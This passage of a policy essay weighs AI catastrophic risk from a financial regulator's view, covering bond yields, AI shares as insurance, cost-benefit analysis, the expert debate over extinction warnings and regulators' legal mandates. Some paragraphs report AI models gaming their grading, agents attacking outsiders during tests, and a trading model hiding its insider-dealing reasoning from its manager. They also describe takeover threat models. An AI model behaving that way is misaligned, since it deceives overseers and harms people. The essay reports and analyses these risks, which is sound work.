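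Even if investors did notice the risk, interest rates would rise only slightly. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds up to a 26% chance within 30 years, yet by the formula it raises the interest rate by only one percentage point. A 10% chance over 30 years, which most people would find appalling, raises it by about 0.35 points. Low rates in 2022 were therefore decent evidence that investors did not expect 30% growth soon, but much weaker evidence that they saw no danger.

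It is also unclear whether anyone would correct the interest rate if it was wrong. A trader who expects other people to become worried later can bet on rates rising and spend the profit before the catastrophe. But she has to be right about when they will become worried, and if they never do, she loses money every year until the catastrophe. She could instead borrow money and spend it now, but if she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, then by her own estimate there is an 80% chance that she will have to repay it.

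The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Chow and colleagues point out that the prospect of a disaster people would survive tends to lower real rates, because people save more to prepare for it. Uncertainty about growth also lowers rates. If *γ* is 2 and investors' forecasts of growth have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the usual correction takes two points off the rate. And growth may not reduce people's desire to save if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, or if people mainly care about keeping up with their neighbours. These last two objections apply only to the growth half of the argument, since the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

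The effect of AI on interest rates also depends on who gets the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who models households that differ. In his baseline case, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) got the opposite result from a model in which households compete for wealth because it will determine how much AI labour each of them controls. Since reasonable assumptions can produce either result, regulators should be cautious about inferring investors' expectations of AI from bond prices.

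### What happened to yields when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tried to infer investors' views of AI from US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. A simple theory predicts that impressive new models should push yields up. Instead, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their median date for general AI. Around the other 13, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

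In the simplest model, investors must have concluded either that consumption would grow more slowly or that an extreme outcome, such as extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters, was less likely. It would be strange for a better AI model to reassure people on both counts. Andrews and Farboodi partly tested the extinction explanation with the cancelling ratio described above, comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones due on the same date. The ratio moved, which a change in the probability of extinction would not have caused, so such a change cannot be the whole explanation. Other possibilities are that AI shifts wealth towards rich people who save more of it, or that it improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer.

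The sample is small, and the result for all 30 dates is clearer over three weeks on either side of each release than over six. But Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found a move in the same direction. They studied the natural rate, the real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, which has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. Their estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around AI releases. News about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the overall rise and central bank news explained none, and they call the rest a puzzle.

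### Why higher yields in 2026 are not a warning of doom

High interest rates are not necessarily evidence for transformative AI, even if low rates were evidence against it. The US ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The German-language article *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that investors at a November auction got the highest real yield on a ten-year inflation-linked bond since July 2002. Attributing the whole 1.3-point increase to *δ* would imply that investors see a 12% chance of extinction within ten years, while attributing it to *g* would imply only that they expect slightly faster economic growth. The yield alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and the increase could have other causes.

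Energy is the most obvious alternative explanation. According to Financial Express' *Why US Treasury yields are hitting levels not seen in decades*, the war between the United States and Iran pushed up oil prices, US inflation rose from 2.4% in February to 3.7% in September, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Inflation alone should not raise the yield on an inflation-linked bond, which already compensates its owner for rising prices. But real yields do rise when a central bank raises rates to fight inflation. The Bank of England attributes most of the rise in British yields to higher expected policy rates, which it puts down to energy prices and resilient growth.

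Government debt could also explain high long-term yields. The United States owes more than $40 trillion, and investors may want extra interest for lending to it over decades. Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, treated a sharp fall in AI shares in November as a test of this. Yields on two-year and ten-year bonds fell with the shares, but the yield that markets implied for a ten-year bond bought ten years from now did not. Brooks concluded that fiscal stress, not AI, was keeping long-term yields up, according to Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*.

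Others give AI more weight, though for reasons unrelated to extinction. Companies are borrowing huge sums to build data centres, and they compete with the government for the same savings. This borrowing pushes up interest rates whether or not anyone believes that AI will transform the world or end it. The bank ING attributes about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly to hopes of growth, while Christian Stracke of the bond investor PIMCO thinks AI's demand for capital is the main cause. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter think the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

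When fear about AI did move the bond market, yields fell. On 22 October, worries about AI shares, along with trouble in France and the Middle East, led investors to buy US government bonds. Some yields fell by as much as 0.2 percentage points in a day, according to The Straits Times' *Treasuries surge as worldwide worries spark rush to safety*. Investors buy bonds in a panic because they expect to be alive to be repaid. The drop was more than half the size of the change the formula would produce for a 10% risk of extinction over 30 years.

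Halperin still held his view in March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%. He said in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what investors would demand if they expected 30% growth. He also thought that AI companies' borrowing was probably raising rates already, and that even 5% growth would be hard to detect from them. That seems right, and it means a central bank should not wait for a signal from the bond market that AI has become dangerous.

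### AI shares as insurance

High prices for AI shares may partly reflect buyers' fear of AI, not just confidence in it. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models an investor who worries that AI will take her income. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's outline and a set of tests for it, and AI agents wrote nearly all the rest.

A "singularity" in the model is a sudden jump in what AI can produce. Total output rises by half, but most of the gain goes to the founders and early backers of private AI companies, and the typical household consumes 25% less. The household can't insure itself by buying a stake in those companies, because their owners don't sell to the public and some of the companies don't exist yet, so it buys listed AI shares as the next best option. In a singularity, the dividends on those shares more than triple, while dividends from other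 companies rise by a fifth. The household receives this money when it is poorer and an extra pound is worth about three times as much to it, so it will pay more for AI shares than their average profits would justify.

The table gives the share price as a multiple of the yearly dividend when the chance of a singularity is 1% a year.

| Share of singularities that cause extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI price multiple relative to others |
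|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Extinction risk weakens a household's motive to buy AI shares as insurance against a singularity, because the shares are worthless to the household if everyone dies. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the shares pay out in only four-fifths of the cases the household wanted to insure against. Extinction risk also reduces the value of other shares, but by less, because less of their value depends on a singularity.

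Extinction here replaces some of the futures in which AI shares would have done best, so it changes what investors can expect if they survive. The narrowing is therefore consistent with the earlier result that extinction cancels out when one asset's price is divided by another's. The same narrowing would occur if investors came to think a singularity less likely, so an observer still could not tell from the prices how worried investors were about extinction.

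Chen fairly calls the magnitudes "broadly suggestive". AI-heavy share indices have outpaced the wider market, but ordinary optimism about profits would have the same effect. The paper also finds that households unable to insure themselves may rationally want to block AI even when society as a whole would gain. Chen warns that this result is wrong as written, because it holds only if the model leaves out extinction. His objection doesn't affect the more basic point that a person can buy AI shares because she expects AI to hurt her. Someone who buys shares in Anthropic's offering may still believe what its prospectus says about existential risk.

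In the same model, a government could offer better insurance than the stock market does. In a more violent singularity, output rises tenfold but the household's consumption halves. If the government taxed the AI owners at 30% and wasted more than a quarter of the proceeds, the household would still consume three and a half times as much as before, so money can in principle repair the harm of losing one's livelihood to AI.

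### Fat tails and cost-benefit analysis

Before adopting a rule, regulators generally weigh its cost against the harm it should prevent. Suppose stricter capital requirements would cost an economy £2 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a £1 trillion banking crisis from 2% to 1%. The expected benefit is £10 billion a year, so the rule is worth adopting.

This method fails if the probability of damage falls too slowly as the damage grows. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance of losing £2 billion, a one-in-four chance of losing £4 billion, a one-in-eight chance of losing £8 billion, and so on without end. Each possible loss adds £1 billion to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Distributions in which extreme outcomes stay this likely have "fat tails".

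Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that a lack of data can itself produce fat tails. With only a few observations, an analyst is unsure of both the average outcome and how far outcomes can stray from it. Allowing for the second uncertainty makes extremes much more likely. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption about welfare, that the value of an extra loaf of bread rises without limit as people approach starvation. Together, these implied that society should give up almost anything to carry a little consumption into the worst possible future. He did not recommend infinite spending, but concluded that the answer depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail, and that economists should be less confident about the precise figures they give to policymakers.

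William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the result needs both assumptions and that the assumption about welfare is implausible. People drive to work and accept dangerous jobs for slightly more pay, so they do not put an infinite value on avoiding a small chance of death. Robert Pindyck of MIT added that if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. With Ian Martin, he later showed that it can be a mistake to avert every catastrophe, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own, because paying to avert one leaves society with less to spend on the rest.

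These criticisms rule out infinite values, but the case for spending a lot remains strong. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses finite values in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending about 5% of national income each year. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Growiec and Prettner also conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that society spends far too little on AI safety, even under fairly conservative assumptions.

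In Weitzman's worst case, people survive but are starving, so anything saved for them would be priceless. Capital, cash reserves and emergency lending also carry resources into a bad future, so they may be very valuable in a catastrophe that people survive, but they would be worthless if everyone died. Money spent against extinction therefore has to go towards preventing it, and the hard part is estimating how much a given rule would reduce the risk.

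If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a rule that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion. Almost any rule would pass a cost-benefit test if its supporters could claim so small an effect without evidence. A higher capital requirement on loans to AI developers might reduce the risk by that much, but it might also do nothing, or make matters worse by driving developers to less careful lenders. Regulators have no past cases from which to estimate the odds.

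## Is the catastrophic framing overstated?

Regulators have no past cases to count, so they have to decide which experts to believe, and the experts disagree sharply. Some people who have worked on AI for decades think it may soon kill much of humanity. Others who follow it just as closely think these warnings are sincere but wrong, and that they hinder useful precautions.

### What the warnings rest on

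In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, backed him. Christiano had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Forbes Australia reported that in November he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years.

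The worry about an AI takeover starts from how developers train models. Training rewards a model for scoring well, and a model can score well without being helpful. If the reward depends on software passing a set of tests, the model may learn to make bad software pass rather than to write good software. Models are already learning to game their grading, but a takeover is a prediction. It would require the habit to persist in much more capable systems, and those systems would have to overcome the people trying to stop them.

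Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, said at the same Toronto event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. In September he had told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that on another occasion he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20% within 20 years, but added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings".

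According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, while judging current models low-risk. The two views are compatible because the danger he fears would come from later models, so tests of today's models cannot show whether he is right.

In October, Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. His advice implies that these employees can't make the companies safe enough from the inside, which is a judgement about how companies behave under competition.

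AI developers have issued similar warnings. In June Anthropic called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause", arguing that AI was approaching the point where it improves itself and humans lose meaningful oversight. Its evidence included that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body with the power to slow development. The 80% figure doesn't establish a loss of oversight, since people could still choose what to build and check the result.

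### How quickly capability becomes power

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, the best-known sceptics, call AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change more slowly than models do, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The argument goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which classed AI with electricity and the internet.

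Evidence from finance gives some support to the view that the catastrophic framing is overstated. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, but only 5% of asset managers in a survey this year had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*.

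AI adoption may not be slow everywhere. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Slow institutions also do little to slow attackers. A drug company needs a regulator's approval and willing patients, but a criminal breaking into a bank needs neither. The argument from slow adoption is therefore much more useful for predicting economic growth than for ruling out misuse.

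Kapoor and his co-authors largely accept this. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that would work even if bad actors had the models or the models misbehaved. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. In a separate essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor allow that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet, a possibility raised by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and they think it deserves study. They reject the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence, but a payments regulator could accept nearly everything they say and still prepare for a catastrophe.

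The dispute over extinction depends heavily on whether AI can automate AI research. If it can, models might improve too fast for any institution to keep up. Kapoor and colleagues found that leading agents could not yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. They see a growing gap between how agents perform on such work and on tasks whose results are easy to check. But developers have released stronger models since that test, and the group plans to repeat it. People who fear an AI takeover add that a capable enough system could persuade, pay or deceive its way past obstacles that slow everyone else.

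### Whether warning signs will come first

If AI disasters build up gradually, a regulator can wait for the first small ones and respond, but waiting would leave it too late to prevent a catastrophe that came without a clear earlier warning.

There have been warning signs so far, which fits the view that AI systems will misbehave visibly before they can do irreparable damage. In the summer of 2026, agents attacked outsiders during tests at OpenAI and AISI, and people found out and stopped them. OpenAI later postponed a new model because internal tests raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions, according to HotNews.ro's *Secretarul Trezoreriei SUA îi compară pe șefii din AI cu Hannibal Lecter*.

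It is less reassuring that hardly anyone outside the field noticed the summer's hacks, since a warning helps only if someone acts on it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the hacks got far less attention than Coxon's resignation, which doesn't surprise them because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem.

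A system might also conceal the signs. In October Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank (ECB) cited an experiment in which an AI model acting as a trader used inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. The researchers caught it, but they could not have reported a case in which a model fooled them completely. The record of visible failures is therefore weaker evidence for the gradual view than it appears to be.

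### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Some of the expert estimates are similar when converted to annual rates. A 10% chance over ten years and a 20% chance over 20 years both come to roughly 1% a year. This agreement proves little, because Hubinger was estimating extinction while Hinton was estimating a broader "catastrophic harm". The experts also read and quote one another, so their estimates are not independent.

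*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that any estimate of extinction risk should start from zero, because actuaries begin with how often something has happened and human extinction never has. But only survivors can consult that record, and it doesn't show how far from zero the estimate should move. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that something will happen next year, if it has not happened in *n* years, at 1/(*n* + 2). That chance is about one in 300,000 if *n* is the roughly 300,000 years humans have existed, and one in six if *n* is the four years ChatGPT has existed. The first figure doesn't account for AI being new and the second rests on almost no data, so neither is a sound basis for regulation.

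Central banks already have a way to act without estimating a probability. In a March speech on the limits of measured risk, *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty*, Lagarde (2026) said the world economy was moving into "genuine uncertainty", as The Brussels Times reports in *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*. She said the ECB now relied more on working through several plausible futures than on past data. In one such scenario, from March 2022, inflation exceeded 7% that year, and actual inflation was over 8%.

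Scenario analysis suits a survivable AI catastrophe well enough, although an AI scenario is harder to write than an inflation scenario because economists have seen inflation before. A supervisor can ask whether banks could operate after a two-week blackout even if it doesn't know how likely one is. But it needs some idea of the likelihood before it imposes expensive requirements.

### Are the warnings marketing?

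A company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is powerful. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* pointed out that in June both companies published their warnings within about two weeks of filing confidentially to go public. In the same period, Anthropic released its most capable public model yet, and both companies offered customers free or extra use of their coding tools. On this view, calls for international coordination require no sacrifice from the companies and let them say later that they warned everyone. Strict rules could also burden smaller competitors more than the companies asking for them.

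The companies answer that a developer who stopped alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, has said that nobody can make AI safe from second place. This argument may be sincere, but it also justifies doing what is most profitable.

Marketing is a weaker explanation for warnings from people who gain nothing from sales. Coxon gave up his job, and Bengio is urging others to give up theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have good reason to welcome the marketing theory, reject it and think the warnings are sincere but mistaken. Companies are also not the only ones with interests. *AI risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, described a debate in which business revenue motivated some factions and national security motivated others. A government that wants to stay ahead of China has a reason to play down danger.

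A regulator can ask a company for the test results and incident records behind a warning. These will be equally informative whether the company issued the warning out of concern or as advertising, so the regulator does not have to determine the company's motives.

### What false alarms cost

Lajoie and Sridhar's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) compared the fear of extinction to a familiar Hollywood plot. Such critics are partly worried about attention. A politician who hears a long list of AI dangers will remember only a few, and if extinction is one of them, it may displace a less dramatic one, such as biased models deciding who gets a mortgage. For a financial supervisor, the neglected work would include fraud, discrimination in lending and models that predict repayment poorly.

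The fear that catastrophic risk will draw attention away from harms such as discrimination is reasonable, but there is little sign of this among financial supervisors so far. The dangers Lagarde listed in October were herding, collusion between trading programs, cyber attacks and loss of access to foreign models. If anything has pushed discrimination down the list, it is probably cyber attacks, which have done real damage. Some of the work on the two problems also overlaps, since a supervisor who knows which models a bank uses and who can override them is better placed to find both an unfair loan decision and a dangerous agent.

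Mistaken alarm can do other damage. People act on a central bank's warnings with their own money, so a careless warning could start the panic it was meant to prevent. The ESRB's own advisers cautioned against overreacting. Restrictions can do harm too. In June an American export-control order led one developer to cut Europe off from two advanced models. Access to one returned within weeks, but the other stayed limited to organisations approved by the US government. A European bank that relied on such a model to find flaws in its software would have been less safe while it lacked access.

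Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that too little alarm is also harmful, and give pandemics as an example. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person each year. Governments did not pay, and even after COVID-19 they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Voters seem to reward disaster relief more than preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor understand why this tempts people to issue louder warnings, but doubt that doing so leads to better policy.

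### What financial officials have said

Lagarde has come closest to the language of catastrophe. In Venice on 17 June, she said the world would eventually need some form of global governance for AI, like the Cold War non-proliferation agreements. Stan (2026), in *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises*, and other reporters made this their headline. But the rest of the speech was about finance. Investor.bg's *Кристин Лагард* (in Bulgarian) reports her saying that the real risk was the upheaval AI could cause, more than AI itself, and that financial crises had destroyed more jobs and savings than technology ever had. The ECB had tested 109 banks against a severe cyberattack scenario, and the banks had fixed most of the weaknesses it found.

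Lagarde's comparison with nuclear treaties fits AI chips better than trained models. Nuclear treaties work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to track. The most advanced AI chips have a similar bottleneck. Lagarde noted in March that one Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the machines needed to make them, and that TSMC in Taiwan dominates production. A trained model, however, is a file, and inspectors cannot count the copies once its developer has published it. In March she had asked only for "minimum viable" cooperation with rivals on AI safety.

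Officials at other institutions have mostly warned about financial dangers. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the IMF, warned in June that criminals could turn models like Mythos against the financial system and called it "just the beginning", according to *Lagarde Urges Nuclear-Style AI Treaty After 109-Bank ECB Test*. Her colleague Tobias Adrian's speech the same month, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026), was about the share prices of AI companies and AI's effects on lending and trading. The Next Web (2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements compared the possible effect of an AI investment bust on credit markets with the 2008 financial crisis.

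Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, has declined to take sides, describing the Fed's role in November as "neither advocacy nor opposition" and its job as preparing "for whatever comes next" (The Standard, *Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'*). Fed staff are drawing up plans for outcomes ranging from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*).

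The clearest rejection has come from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In an interview in early October, he dismissed the extinction warnings as scaremongering without solutions and said that AI executives who wanted regulation should slow down on their own. He compared them to the fictional murderer Hannibal Lecter begging someone to stop him before he kills again. President Trump had gone further and called the warnings a hoax, according to 新浪财经's Chinese-language report *贝森特批评AI风险警告是危言耸听* (2026).

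Yet Bessent also said in that interview that the government had to prepare for every possibility. He told Congress in September that his department had worked on AI safety "nonstop" since Anthropic announced Mythos, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. The Treasury also helps run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Bessent mocks people who call for the global governance that Lagarde wants, but both have spent the year getting banks ready for cyber attacks.

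### Which actions are worth taking on either view

RAND (2026) argues that because experts differ so much about AI's speed and dangers, governments should aim for resilience, meaning the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. More than 50 specialists gave ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* differing accounts of the term, from restoring deleted data to proving compliance. Before a supervisor can enforce resilience, it needs to be defined as something a bank can pass or fail, such as resuming payments within a day.

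Regulators can identify the actions that are worth taking whatever the size of the catastrophic risk by comparing each action's cost with its everyday benefits. Suppose that practising recovery from a cyber attack costs banks £100 million a year and saves them £150 million in losses from ordinary outages. The practice is then worth doing even if AI never causes a catastrophe.

Suppose that a limit on lending to AI developers costs the economy £20 billion a year and saves £1 billion in bad loans. To break even, it has to provide another £19 billion a year in benefits by making a catastrophe less likely. If the catastrophe would cost £10 trillion and the limit would remove a tenth of the risk, the limit breaks even when the risk is 1.9% a year. If it would remove only a hundredth, the risk has to be 19% a year. With damage of £100 trillion, these thresholds fall to 0.19% and 1.9%. People who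 agreed about the danger could therefore still disagree about the limit, because they might expect it to remove different shares of the risk.

The table applies the same reasoning to several actions, assuming that the law allows them.

| Action | If a catastrophe is very unlikely | If the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Practise restoring payments after an attack | Shortens ordinary outages | Reduces suffering in a catastrophe people survive |
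| Find out which models and suppliers firms share | Reveals ordinary weak points | Shows where one failure would spread |
| Collect reports of AI failures at financial firms | Helps to catch fraud and faulty models | May give early warning |
| Draft emergency rules without applying them | Wastes some staff time | Saves weeks when they matter |
| Restrict finance for the most advanced AI | Costs a lot for little benefit | Helps only if it slows dangerous work and other lenders don't step in |
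| Forbid banks to use advanced AI | Loses useful tools, including defences | Does little, since the main danger starts outside banks |

The first three measures are worthwhile on either view, and so is drafting emergency rules, since it takes few resources. Forbidding banks to use advanced AI seems a poor choice on both. Only the case for restricting finance for AI developers depends on the size of the risk. A regulator who expects warning signs can wait for them before imposing the restriction. One who expects none would have to act on today's evidence, and would need good reason to think that developers could not raise the money elsewhere.

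## Do financial regulators have the legal authority to act?

A regulator would need a law that allowed it to restrict finance for AI developers. Legislatures give regulators powers for particular purposes, and a court can overturn a decision that serves some other purpose, however worthy. In the leading British case, *Padfield* (1968), the judges held that a minister must use a power to promote the aims of the Act that created it. For financial regulators, those aims concern the financial system and the people who put money into it, and it is debatable how far they extend to dangers that start elsewhere.

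### What the mandates cover

The Bank of England Act 1998, as amended in 2012, requires the Financial Policy Committee to help the Bank protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system, mainly by identifying, monitoring and reducing systemic risks. The Act defines these as risks to the stability of the system or a significant part of it, wherever they arise. An AI-enabled attack on a power company therefore counts if it could stop payments on a large scale. The committee must also support the government's economic policy, subject to this main objective. The Act does not authorise anything the committee thinks would significantly damage the financial sector's contribution to long-term growth.

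The committee's authority is less clear when AI harms the public other than through the financial system. If someone used AI to make a dangerous virus, the committee could certainly ask whether banks would survive the pandemic. On the more natural reading of the law, though, protecting people from the virus is a matter for other parts of government. A lawyer might argue for a broader reading, on the grounds that any large enough disaster will damage banks, so preventing it protects financial stability. But the same argument would put the committee in charge of nuclear weapons and asteroids, and Parliament gave it no tools for either.

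The American equivalent is the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which Congress created through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its members include the main federal financial regulators. One of its purposes is to identify risks to US financial stability that could arise "outside the financial services marketplace" (Federal Register, 2026). This means a risk can start in an AI laboratory, as long as it threatens financial stability. In March 2026 the council proposed to define such a threat as damage to financial markets, or to the channelling of savings to borrowers, bad enough to severely hurt the wider economy. Under that definition, an AI accident that killed thousands of people but left markets working would not count as a threat to financial stability.

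The SEC's duties sound broader, because its statutes require it to act in the public interest as well as to protect investors. But the Supreme Court ruled in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976) that "public interest" in a regulatory law takes its meaning from the law's purposes and is not a general licence to promote public welfare. The SEC can therefore act against a developer that misleads investors about a danger, but not against one that honestly discloses the danger and carries on. It can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days, which would not stop the company from training models.

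American courts have become less willing to let agencies use old laws to claim new powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. A securities rule designed to slow AI development would very likely face a legal challenge on that ground.

Bank supervisors have more scope to act because they can influence AI developers through the banks that lend to them. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) could raise the capital requirement on loans to AI companies if it thought the companies might not repay. If it did so to slow AI, it would be using its power for the wrong purpose. A supervisor might have both reasons, and a court would struggle to separate them. But the size of the increase would have to be justified by the risk of default. A requirement ten times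 what the expected losses could justify would show that the supervisor was also trying to slow AI.

### Why AI developers fall outside the perimeter

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can place a company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. Two-thirds of the council's voting members must agree, including the chair. The current chair, Scott Bessent, has dismissed the extinction warnings as scaremongering.

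An AI developer would fail an earlier test, because the power covers only a "nonbank financial company", which must be "predominantly engaged" in financial activities. Under Dodd-Frank, at least 85% of the company's revenue or of its assets must come from, or relate to, activities such as lending, insurance or dealing in securities. Processing financial data for other companies can count, but no leading developer comes close to earning 85% of its revenue from it. There is an exception for companies that organise themselves to evade the law, but it covers only their financial activities.

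Designation would also be poorly suited to reducing catastrophic risk from AI. The Federal Reserve would set standards for the company's capital and access to cash to make it less likely to fail financially. But a developer might be most dangerous when it has plenty of money and is training its strongest model.

FSOC has rarely used this power, even on companies that meet the 85% test. It designated four companies, all in 2013 and 2014: the insurers AIG, Prudential Financial and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. None is still designated. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation, partly because FSOC had not considered what designation would cost the company. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that FSOC has not designated any company in more than a decade.

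The 2026 proposal would make designation harder. The council would first look for risky activities across the market and ask existing regulators to deal with them, and would consider designating a single company only if that failed. It would then weigh the costs of designation against the benefits, a requirement that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) links to the MetLife ruling. It would also estimate how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. Guidance from 2023 had dropped that estimate and set a lower threshold for what counts as a threat.

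Another part of the proposal, which could matter more for AI, would have the council treat obstacles to economic growth, including unduly burdensome financial regulation, as a potential risk to financial stability. A future council might then conclude that a limit on lending to AI developers itself threatened stability.

FSOC has a separate power to designate financial market utilities, which run systems for transferring or settling payments and securities among financial institutions. The 85% test doesn't apply to them. In 2012 the council designated eight, mostly clearing houses. A developer wouldn't become a utility by selling a model to a clearing house, but it might if it built a network through which AI agents settled payments with one another's banks. The council could then designate it if a failure would threaten the financial system. Supervision would cover how safely the network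 settled payments, and would cover the models only where they affected that.

### Overseeing developers as suppliers

Regulators have a better chance of reaching developers through what banks buy from them. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 196 British financial firms in 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems the firms considered most important. Three companies accounted for 54% of the firms' relationships with model suppliers.

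Britain's critical third parties regime, which Parliament created in 2023, is meant to address financial firms' dependence on outside suppliers. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, the Treasury may designate a supplier as critical if a failure or disruption of its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The regulators usually recommend a company, and the Treasury then consults that company before deciding.

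For the first three years the Treasury designated nobody. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, called on it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The committee said the Financial Policy Committee should, if necessary, use its power to make recommendations to the Treasury. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) confirmed that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if the failure of the provider's services would endanger financial stability. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, complained in April that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable" (Insurance Journal).

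The Treasury designated its first four suppliers in July: units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. These five companies provide services such as trading platforms, market data and payment software. By early December the Treasury had met the part of the committee's demand that concerned cloud providers, but it had not designated a specialist AI developer.

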